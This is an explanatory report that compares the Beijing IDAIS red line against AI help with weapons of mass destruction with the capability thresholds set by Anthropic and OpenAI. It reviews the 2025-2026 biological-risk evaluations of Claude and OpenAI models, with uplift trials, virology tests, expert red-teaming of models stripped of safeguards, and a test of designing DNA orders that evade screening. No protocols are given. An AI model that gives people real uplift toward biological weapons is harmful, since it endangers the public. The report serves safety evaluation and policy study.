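# The 2025 biological-weapons precautions at Anthropic and OpenAI and the scientists' red line on weapons assistance

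## The scientists' red line and the company thresholds

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and declared a red line for AI, that no system should ever substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, under heightened protections because the companies could not rule out that these models would help people with modest training make biological weapons. Did those releases cross the scientists' red line?

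Much of the disagreement comes from differences in wording on several important points. The scientists and the companies wrote their limits separately and for different purposes.

### What the scientists signed in Beijing

The Beijing meeting was part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, convened the first meeting in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum supports the series and, according to its page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, takes no money from corporate AI labs. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far: Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The last two took place after the release of Claude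 Opus 4, so only the texts from the first three existed when Anthropic made its decision.

The scientists recommended red lines from the start, in the Oxford statement, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). If a system crossed one, its developer would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. The signatories did not specify the lines, but they warned that advanced systems might soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction.

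Five months later, at a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the group specified its red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things AI systems should not do: copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, assist weapon development, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive their makers and regulators. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the group Concordia AI, counted 24 signatories. They included Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, the former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs Fu Ying, and the leadership of the Beijing Academy of AI, which co-hosted the meeting. Zhang Peng, head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, also signed. The newsletter called those two names notable but pointed out that the text has no binding requirements, so neither company had committed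 to anything concrete. The organisers' list shows nobody from Anthropic or OpenAI among the Beijing signatories. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in Venice six months later.

The weapons clause is one sentence. Its first half forbids any AI to "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", but almost every word in that phrase is open to interpretation.

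The signatories wrote "substantially increase" without giving a baseline for the increase. The baseline could be a person with a search engine and a library, or a person who already has last year's chatbot. They also gave no number or test for "substantially".

"Actors" includes a lone student, a terrorist group, a professional virologist and a state laboratory, and the same answer from a model is far more useful to some of them than to others. Russell, one of the signatories, acknowledged this difficulty a year later in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). He and eight co-authors proposed that a good red line should be clear, obviously justified and universal, but conceded that a ban on "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define clearly because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user intends and already knows.

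"Design", by contrast, is a narrow term that means working out what a weapon should be. Somebody who copies a known weapon may obtain the materials, produce it and release it without designing anything. The scientists signed a statement that used the word "design", but there are signs that they meant more than the word strictly covers. They headed the clause "Assisting Weapon Development", and a week later the organisers' own announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), summarised it as a ban on systems that "enable building weapons of mass destruction". Noema magazine included the same paraphrase in brackets when it printed the Venice statement as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

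The scientists did not define "weapons of mass destruction" either. The World Economic Forum publication takes the term to include biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which is the usual reading.

The second half of the sentence, which adds that no AI system should "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention", is odder, because these are treaties and bind the states that join them. In the text of the Biological Weapons Convention made available by NTI, an American security organisation, the first article begins "Each State Party to this Convention undertakes never in any circumstance" and rules out developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring such weapons. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary from the UN's disarmament office, states also promise not to help anyone else acquire them (Article III) and to take any national measures needed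 to prevent these activities on their own territory (Article IV). A terrorist who makes a biological weapon breaks the domestic law that his government passed under Article IV. Software has no obligations under any of these articles, so read literally, this half of the sentence forbids something an AI system cannot do.

The clause makes sense under either of two looser readings. In the first, an AI system must not do anything that would breach the treaty if a state did it. Since Article III covers assistance to "anyone", this would rule out a model helping a private person acquire a weapon. In the second, "violate" goes with "design", so the clause forbids increasing actors' ability to violate the conventions. The comma in the English text counts against this reading but doesn't rule it out. Either reading would extend the clause well beyond design, because the treaty covers production and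 acquisition as well as development.

The weapons line is also ambiguous because it concerns a change in other people's abilities, whereas three of the other four lines concern what a system is *able* to do and the one on power seeking concerns what a system *does*. A model that holds dangerous knowledge but reliably refuses to share it arguably changes nobody's abilities, so its refusals would count in judging whether it crosses the line. Yet IDAIS also called for governance that keeps "developed or deployed systems" from breaching the lines, without explaining how a developed system that no outsider can reach could much increase an outside actor's ability.

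None of this is surprising in a statement that two dozen people agreed on over two days. One signatory, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, co-wrote *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks* with Guan and colleagues. The paper describes the five lines as "somewhat ad hoc" and says they lack a theory to explain and justify them, though it grants that the statement is a first step.

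### Who has to prove what

Further down the Beijing statement come two demands that bear on the 2025 releases at least as much as the weapons clause does.

The signatories wanted researchers to develop methods to "operationalize these red lines prior to there being a meaningful risk" of a model crossing them. That would mean turning "substantially increase" into a measurable threshold before any model gets near it. The statement does not define one.

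The other is about the burden of proof. IDAIS put the onus on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, and suggested rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Critics usually have to show that a product is dangerous, but here unclear evidence counts against the developer. A developer can therefore fall short in two ways. It might release a model that increases people's ability to design weapons, which crosses the line. Or it might release a harmless model without being able to show that it is harmless, which crosses no line but fails to meet the burden of proof.

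The Beijing text does not specify what should follow from the second kind of failure. It is addressed mainly to governments, which it asks to register large models and to make access to global markets depend on rules that keep out systems that breach the lines. Some of its signatories had been blunter at Oxford. Bengio had called on developers to demonstrate safety before training and deploying, and Russell, as quoted by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, added that "if they cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." But his remark only accompanied a statement, and the Beijing signatories did not include it in their text.

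### Early-warning thresholds in Venice

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, took up enforcement. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' account, participants worked on concrete proposals to keep anyone from breaching the Beijing lines. The resulting IDAIS statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), again places the burden of proof on developers and adds that they must satisfy their own country's authorities that none of their systems, released or not, will breach the Beijing lines or others like them.

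The new element is the signatories' early-warning threshold, a level of capability at which a model "may cross or come close to crossing" a red line. They consider limited testing enough below the threshold but want much stronger assurance above it, because they think testing gives only a coarse picture of what a model can do and cannot by itself guarantee safety.

That stronger assurance is a safety case, a term from other dangerous industries. The World Economic Forum authors follow the UK Ministry of Defence in defining it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The IDAIS signatories went further, asking for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, with independent audits and monitoring after release. They also suggested that states could require independent experts to approve the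 case before a developer trains the model further or deploys it.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes two of the arguments a safety case can rest on. For a weak system, the developer can argue that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That argument no longer works for a system with significantly more dangerous capabilities, but the developer can argue instead that effective safeguards keep those capabilities from causing harm. On this view, a capable model may still be safe to release if the argument about safeguards holds.

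The Venice signatories also wrote that their approach "builds on and harmonizes the existing patchwork of voluntary commitments such as responsible scaling ...". So they treated company policies as a starting point for the early-warning system, but they did not say that any particular company had set its thresholds correctly.

### How the company policies work

A responsible scaling policy is a company's promise to match its protections to its models' capabilities. It centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which the policy requires stronger protections. These protections, called safeguards, include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering harmful questions or answers, monitoring how people use the model, and restricting who can access it. Companies report their tests and safeguards in a system card, published when they release a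 model. Both Anthropic and OpenAI reserve the right to withhold sensitive details, so outsiders judge these decisions on the evidence the developer chooses to disclose.

The biological tests are meant to estimate uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet. If, in an invented example, 20 out of 100 people complete a laboratory task with a search engine and 30 out of 100 complete it with a model, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a 50% increase in successes. Which of these figures sounds "substantial" is partly a matter of taste. In 2025, OpenAI was particularly worried about "novice uplift", which Fortune (2025) explained as letting people with limited scientific knowledge create dangerous weapons.

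The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect on 14 May 2025 has two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can "significantly help" individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. An appendix instead refers to help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying them, which is an easier condition to meet. In the same appendix, Anthropic compares what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes they have funding, up to a year and no specialist expertise at the start. Anthropic admits in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice. It also says that it is unsure how to choose a specific threshold and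 that it keeps a confidential list of the capabilities that worry it most.

CBRN-4, the higher level, covers models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic currently describes such a model as one that lets a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

A model that reaches CBRN-3 must have the ASL-3 protections (ASL stands for AI Safety Level), which guard against misuse by outsiders and theft of the model by non-state attackers. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, it must act as though the model had passed it. The company foresaw that it might be unable, for a long time, to clear models that are "not demonstrably close" to the threshold. Such a precautionary designation means only that Anthropic could not rule the danger out. Concluding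 that the danger was real would take positive evidence that the model had the ability. The 2025 policy governed the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic has since replaced it, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, takes a similar approach. A model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means help beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model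 reaches the next level, Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. At that level, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out what protections would suffice.

OpenAI's framework has no written default for unclear cases like Anthropic's. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and uses "holistic judgment" to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold, or it may ask for more research. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision.

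### The three limits side by side

| | IDAIS, Beijing clause | Anthropic, CBRN-3 | OpenAI, High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is helped | "Actors", without limit | People or groups with a basic technical background | Novices: anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| With what activity | Designing weapons; the second half refers to the weapons conventions | Creating or obtaining weapons, and deploying them | Creating threats |
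| How much | "Substantially" | "Significantly" | "Meaningful" help that enables creation |
| With which weapons | Weapons of mass destruction, undefined | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Known biological and chemical threats |
| Compared with what | Not stated | Online resources of 2023, with funding and up to a year | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| What follows | It must never happen | ASL-3 protections | High-standard safeguards before release |

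The clearest mismatch is that the Beijing clause is about designing weapons, while both companies' lower thresholds, CBRN-3 and High, are about helping a beginner make one that already exists. New weapons fall under the next level up, where Anthropic gives "novel weapons design" as an example of CBRN-4 and OpenAI reserves Critical for novel threats and fully automated production. On a strict reading of the clause, a model could reach CBRN-3 or High without crossing the red line. It could also cross the red line without reaching either threshold, by helping a skilled weapons designer in ways that wouldn't help a beginner.

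The weapons covered also differ. OpenAI does not count nuclear or radiological help towards its High threshold. It keeps such help in a separate research category, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and the company cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

The choice of baseline also affects whether a model crosses a threshold. Both companies compare a new model with a fixed year in the past, so they count everything that AI has contributed since then. If they compared it with whatever is available today, each new model might offer only a little more than the one before, and no single release would count as a substantial increase, however far the whole series had advanced. The Beijing signatories did not specify a baseline, so either method is compatible with their red line. The two companies also use different years. OpenAI describes its baseline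 as existing tools without access to frontier AI, while Anthropic does not say whether the "online resources" of 2023 include that year's chatbots.

The companies also apply their thresholds to models stripped of protections, while the Beijing clause, at least on one reading, is about what people can do with the system they actually get. Anthropic tests versions of a model without the safety training that could hide its abilities, and OpenAI uses versions that almost never refuse. That is sensible if the aim is to learn what a thief or a determined attacker could get out of the model.

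As the last row of the table shows, a red line differs in kind from a capability threshold. A red line is supposed to hold whatever anyone else does. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the company has to add protections, and it may then release the model. Both companies also allow themselves to relax this requirement if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI says it would stay more protective than the competitor, and Anthropic says it would press the US government to act.

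That makes the company thresholds look more like Venice's early-warning thresholds than like the Beijing line. But an early-warning threshold has to be lower than the red line to give any warning, and nobody with the authority to do so has said that CBRN-3 and High are lower. The Venice signatories could not have said so, because they met before either company wrote the version in force in 2025.

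## Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 and what followed

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3 protections. Sonnet 4 was released under ASL-2, the baseline for all of the company's earlier models.

### What Anthropic claimed and what it left open

Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger protections. Its *System Card* (2025) explains that the company could not "clearly rule out" that the model had passed the CBRN-3 threshold, the point at which a model could significantly help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic had ruled out that the model needed ASL-4, the next level up, and called the ASL-3 measures precautionary and provisional. It continued testing and kept open the option of removing the protections if the model turned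 out to be below the threshold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME magazine that someone could try to make a dangerous virus and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Strictly speaking, this is the same claim as "we cannot rule it out", but it sounds much more like a finding.

Anthropic made part of the decision before the tests. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to put its next most advanced model under ASL-3 even if it had not established that the model needed it. Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 to be sufficient, but it had improved on some weapons-related proxy tasks, and Anthropic expected its successors to come close to the threshold. The company also wanted the protections ready before a model required them, and it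 wanted to start early because it expected to go through several rounds of improvement.

Anthropic would probably have applied the ASL-3 protections to any strong successor to Sonnet 3.7. Its decision to apply them to Opus 4 is therefore weak evidence on its own of what the model could do, and the test results are better evidence.

Anthropic also presented the step as a choice. Its policy does allow the step, but the policy's default for unclear cases left the company little choice once the results were in. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. They had a report from the team that ran the tests, with scores for every version of the model tested during training, and a critique of that report from a second internal team.

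### The biological tests

Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. The company can conclude from a low score that a model lacks the ability being tested, but a high score leaves the question open. Rule-in tests are harder, and a high score on one is evidence of danger. The threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but the published evidence is about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and does not publish the nuclear and radiological results, which come from a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

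These were the main tests aimed at CBRN-3:

| Test | Marks set by Anthropic | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (uplift) | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 | 1.70 | 1.53 |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Rule-out below 0.5; rule-in above 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.55 | Lower |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Rule-out below 0.5; rule-in above 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.635 | Lower |
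| Virology troubleshooting | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above | Above |
| Knowledge questions | Expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| DNA screening | A working design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

The virology tasks gave the most worrying result. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed them with the consultancy Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science. In each task, the model works through a long process of acquiring a pathogen, from planning the work to writing laboratory protocols, and succeeds only if it gets every subtask right. With five attempts allowed, Opus 4 passed the upper mark on one task and scored in the middle zone on the other.

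Anthropic therefore had one piece of positive evidence by its own standard, a rule-in score, when it wrote that it had not determined whether the model was over the threshold. The two are compatible because, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later model Claude Opus 4.6 explains, a rule-in score does not settle the matter automatically. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer weigh all the evidence together. But "could not rule out" is a mild description of results that included a rule-in score.

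Anthropic attributes most of the improvement over earlier models to the genetic sequence design in these tasks, not to the laboratory protocols. The design work is for obtaining an existing pathogen, so it is not weapon design in the strict sense of the Beijing clause, though it is fairly close to it.

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous behaviour, also suggested that the risk had risen. Deloitte staff with long biosecurity experience spent three days in extended conversations with the models, both with and without safety training. They then judged, without a numerical threshold, whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They noted that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, while Sonnet 4 seemed similar to Sonnet 3.7. Several outside testers also told Anthropic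 that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before, but that it still made critical errors, which they thought would have prevented success for "many actors".

The other results showed little change or were uninformative. In 2024, Deloitte gave 33 questions it had written about biological weapons to novices with science degrees, people with degrees in the field and experts with doctorates. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, one fewer than its two predecessors. Anthropic put little trust in this test because people grade the answers by hand and the scores vary a lot.

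SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test consists of multiple-choice questions that combine text and images, and the model has to pick every correct answer and no wrong ones. Opus 4 scored above the experts' average, but so had Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already cleared. Scoring above that average therefore can't be used to distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

Firms that make DNA to order screen what customers ask for. The DNA-screening test measures whether a model can design an order that would get past this screening and still work. Across ten pathogens, the models managed one or the other but never both. In August, Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) corrected two scores behind this result that the company had displayed wrongly, but the overall result stayed the same. In the original card, Anthropic had offered a tentative biological explanation for a drop in one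 of those scores.

Anthropic also tested for the higher threshold, CBRN-4. These tests concern making something new, so they are the most relevant evidence in the card if "design" in the Beijing clause is read strictly. Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on questions about engineering harmless organisms and on short computational biology tasks. It could not complete the computational tasks consistently, even with specialist tools. Expert testers thought it unlikely to give substantial help to experts developing a novel threat. The results suggest that Opus 4 was well short of the red line on that reading.

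Anthropic acknowledged that all of these scores are only loosely connected to real attacks. It did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge. Most of the experts it surveyed thought such skill was important, but some thought its value as a barrier was overstated. The company used a probabilistic model to estimate real-world uplift from test scores, and it funded longer studies to improve the estimate. Soon after the release, Ho and Berg examined the gap between test scores and real-world uplift in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI.

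### Why a score of 2.53 did not clear the model

The planning trial best illustrates what "cannot rule out" means in practice. Two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants, who worked in groups of 8 to 10. They had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards and could use its extended reasoning and research tools. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

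The control group averaged 25%, the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% and the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. Dividing 63 by 25 gives an uplift of about 2.5 for Opus 4. Anthropic calculated 2.53, presumably from unrounded scores. Opus 4 improved the plans a great deal, but every participant's plan still had what Anthropic calls critical failures.

Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the highest uplift that would keep the risk at an acceptable level. An uplift of 5 times or more, or a raw gain of at least 0.8 (80 percentage points), would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3.

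The margin was thin. With the control group at 25%, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, seven points above the Opus 4 group's score. Each average also has an error of ±13 points, which puts the control group between 12% and 38% and the Opus 4 group between 50% and 76%. Within those ranges, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 divided by 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 divided by 12), and both of Anthropic's marks lie between these values.

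These extremes exaggerate the doubt, because they require both averages to be wrong at once and in opposite directions. It also matters what the ± stands for, and Anthropic does not specify this for the trial. There are three likely meanings:

- If it is a 95% confidence interval, combining the two errors in the usual way gives an uplift of roughly 1.4 to 4.4.
- If it is the standard deviation of individual scores, the averages are more certain than they look, and with nine people in a group the 95% range is about 1.8 to 3.6.
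- If it is a standard error, the 95% range runs from below 1 to above 7.

All three ranges contain 2.8, so Anthropic's reluctance to clear the model holds up whatever the symbol means. Only the last one reaches 5.

Anthropic did clear Sonnet 4, but the same arithmetic leaves open whether that model's uplift could also exceed 2.8. If the ± is a confidence interval, the uplift could be anywhere from about 1 to 3. If it is a standard deviation, the range stops at about 2.5 and the different treatment makes sense. Either way, Anthropic had other reasons to distinguish the two models, since Sonnet 4 scored lower on both virology tasks and worried the red-teamers less.

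Nobody can score more than 100%, so with the control group at 25%, the largest possible uplift was 4 times and the largest possible raw gain was 0.75. Even if every participant with Opus 4 had produced a perfect plan, the result would have fallen short of both rule-in marks. A model could have reached them only if the control group had scored 20% or less. With the control group's actual score, the trial could clear a model or leave the question open, but it could not have shown that one was dangerous. When a reviewer pointed this out, Anthropic replied that it measures uplift in several ways and is aware that this metric behaves strangely near its cap. That is a reasonable answer, but Anthropic concedes the point in giving it, so the gap between the measured uplift of 2.53 and the rule-in mark of 5 is not reassuring.

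Anthropic had its own reservations about the design. It considers written plans a much weaker proxy for real-world attempts, because they leave out practical skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. It still used a similar uplift threshold, to be cautious.

### The charge that Anthropic had weakened its promises

On the day of the release, a freelance journalist accused Anthropic of abandoning one of its earliest safety commitments. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, specifying both the dangerous capabilities and the tests that would give warning of them. The version in force in May 2025 described the capabilities in general terms but did not include the tests.

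Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. A revision in October 2024 had turned the safety levels into sets of safeguards and dropped the requirement to define the next level in advance. The company also pointed out that it publishes its old policies and describes the major changes. However, the main history page did not highlight this change, and readers had to find it in a marked-up document. Anthropic rejected the suggestion that it could rewrite the policy whenever it liked. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable.

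One reader suggested another defence, that Anthropic had perhaps not "reached ASL-3" in the promise's sense because it had never concluded that Opus 4 was over the CBRN-3 threshold. This may be technically correct, but it would be an awkward argument for the company, because a developer could then take credit for applying the stricter level while avoiding the duties meant to come with it.

Critics also objected to a change in Anthropic's security requirements. About a week before the release, the company revised its policy so that the ASL-3 standard no longer required protection against theft of the model by employees with access to the systems that process its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anthropic called the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was not convinced, because the exception could cover a large number of employees. Other critics disliked the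 timing, which made it look as if the company had weakened the standard because it could not meet it by the release date.

The security complaint seems the more serious of the two because it concerns the protection the model actually had. Still, some of the critics granted that a public policy with tracked changes is far better than none, and that most competitors in May 2025 had done less. The dispute shows how easily a company can move a threshold it has set for itself, though it has no bearing on what Opus 4 could do. Anthropic revised its own thresholds over the following year.

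### From precaution to working assumption

At first Anthropic left open whether Opus 4 was over the threshold. It released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 under ASL-3, again "as a precautionary measure", without running new trials with people or expert red-teaming. Under the policy, a model needs a full assessment only if it is notably more capable than the last one assessed, which means either a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, and its scores on the automated biology tests had barely moved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4, reissued with corrections in September, still stated that the company had not yet determined whether the model was over the threshold. In a later account of the decision, Anthropic again described it as precautionary.

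By November 2025, Anthropic was prioritizing preparations for the next level, ASL-4, for CBRN weapons, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Opus 4.5*. He wrote that the company had kept that model at ASL-3 but did not consider the decision trivial.

Anthropic stopped describing ASL-3 as a precaution with Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. It wrote that it had applied the standard "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities", which is the closest thing to a finding in the series. Opus 4.6 met or crossed the thresholds on every ASL-3 test except DNA screening. It scored 0.79 and 0.90 on the virology tasks, where the rule-in threshold is 0.8, and 48% on the troubleshooting test, more than twice the experts' average.

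The ASL-3 tests that Anthropic listed for Opus 4.6, however, were all automated, and none was a trial with novices. The uplift trials in that card used experts because those trials were aimed at the higher threshold. So the "demonstrated capabilities" are things that the model can do by itself. They don't show how much better a novice does with the model's help, which is what both CBRN-3 and the Beijing clause are about.

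Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the higher threshold, CBRN-4, but admitted that the case was less clear than it would like. In one trial, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to produce new biological workflows. Those who used the model did about twice as well as those with only the internet, though graders judged no plan both highly creative and likely to succeed. Anthropic also acknowledged that most of its automated tests for this level had become too easy, and that it might soon be impossible to clearly rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company was proceeding "on the basis of vibes" and that a model that passes every test for an ability should be presumed to have it unless the tests were poor.

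In the same month Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new version, divides the weapons risk into non-novel and novel chemical and biological weapons. Nuclear and radiological weapons are no longer among the main categories. The company rated the risk from non-novel weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones low but with substantial uncertainty. These ratings take safeguards into account, so a model that would be dangerous without them can still get a low rating.

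The new thresholds are called CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 is recognisably the old CBRN-3 threshold limited to chemical and biological weapons, with the added condition that the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". That definition comes from *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. *CB Threat Models* describes the threshold as "likely crossed", but that may not be Anthropic's wording.

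Anthropic soon reworded CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new text requires that a model could in effect replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new version appears to set a higher bar, since a model could help an expert team a great deal without being able to replace a world-class specialist.

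Anthropic's next big release was a single model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards. In the summary that *Claude Fable 5* reproduces, the company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judges it to be below CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. This admission is closer to the wording of the Beijing clause than anything Anthropic wrote about Opus 4, but it applies to the model without its safeguards.

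From then on, Anthropic routinely treated its strongest models as reaching CB-1, the threshold for non-novel weapons. It did so for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and for Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's September system card. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

Saying that Anthropic "treats" a model "as" having a capability is still a weaker claim than saying the model "has" it, but the reason for the wording has changed since Opus 4. In May 2025, most results were mixed, and Anthropic said it might remove the protections later. By mid-2026, the models had passed nearly all the old tests, and the company was focusing on the question of novel weapons.

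Anthropic has relied more and more on human judgement to answer that question. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* found that the company's case for placing Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold depended mostly on weaknesses that testers had observed, such as poor strategic judgement and a lack of expert-level ideas. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated test for this threshold dated from May. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that tests of this kind would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

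## OpenAI's decisions on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

Eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI took much the same step with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on a virtual computer. On releasing it on 17 July 2025, OpenAI treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, the company's threshold for meaningful help to novices. On 7 August it did the same for GPT-5's thinking model, which reasons at length before it answers.

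OpenAI wrote in both the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice create severe biological harm. It called its approach precautionary in both, but gave a different reason for it each time.

OpenAI cited accumulated progress in its decision on ChatGPT agent. It said its earlier models were "already on the cusp" of the High threshold and the new one was slightly better. Each recent gain looked minor alone, but OpenAI believed that several together could move a model over the threshold.

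OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 "remains on the cusp" and that it was applying the High safeguards mainly to prepare the organisation for stronger updates. This reason has little to do with GPT-5 itself, since a company could give it for any model whose successors it expected to be dangerous.

OpenAI had also expected this, as Fortune reported in June that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, thought some successors of o3, its reasoning model from April, would reach High. As with Anthropic, the designation alone is therefore weak evidence of what the models could do.

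### The tests of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent with o3, mostly using versions without the usual refusals. Four of its tests were sets of written questions:

| Test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Information needed at five stages of creating a biological threat | Both above 20% at every stage | No expert score given |
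| Virology troubleshooting | Working out why virology experiments failed | No higher | Above the average of 40% |
| Protocol troubleshooting | Correcting serious errors in published laboratory procedures | Higher | Below the median of 42% |
| Tacit knowledge | Practical details that people outside the field rarely know | o3 still had the top score in August | Above 63%, the 80th percentile, but below 80%, the score for the experts' most common answers |

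These results show little progress. The virology test could not distinguish the new model from much weaker ones, since even the older GPT-4o scored above the human average. ChatGPT agent had a clear lead only on protocol troubleshooting, where a model that can browse may find an answer online instead of working it out. OpenAI had earlier reported a score of 43% on that test for o3 with browsing, just above the median expert, but the score fell when the company removed more of the contamination from leaked answers.

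Eight outside testers from SecureBio, which also supplied tests to Anthropic, saw more of a difference between ChatGPT agent and o3. They found the two roughly level on most tasks, but ChatGPT agent was better when a task required finding and combining many sources. They thought this gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

SecureBio's clearest result comes from a very hard test called World-Class Biology. SecureBio picked ten questions that required a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. A model with o3's average chance on each question would get four or more right about one time in twenty, so the improvement is probably real. But choosing questions that o3 was bad at and that suited a system built for searching favoured ChatGPT agent.

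ChatGPT agent failed 15 hard virology questions that o3 also usually failed. It scored below o3 on two other question sets, but those scores probably understate its ability because the product had apparently changed during testing and begun answering after a single short step.

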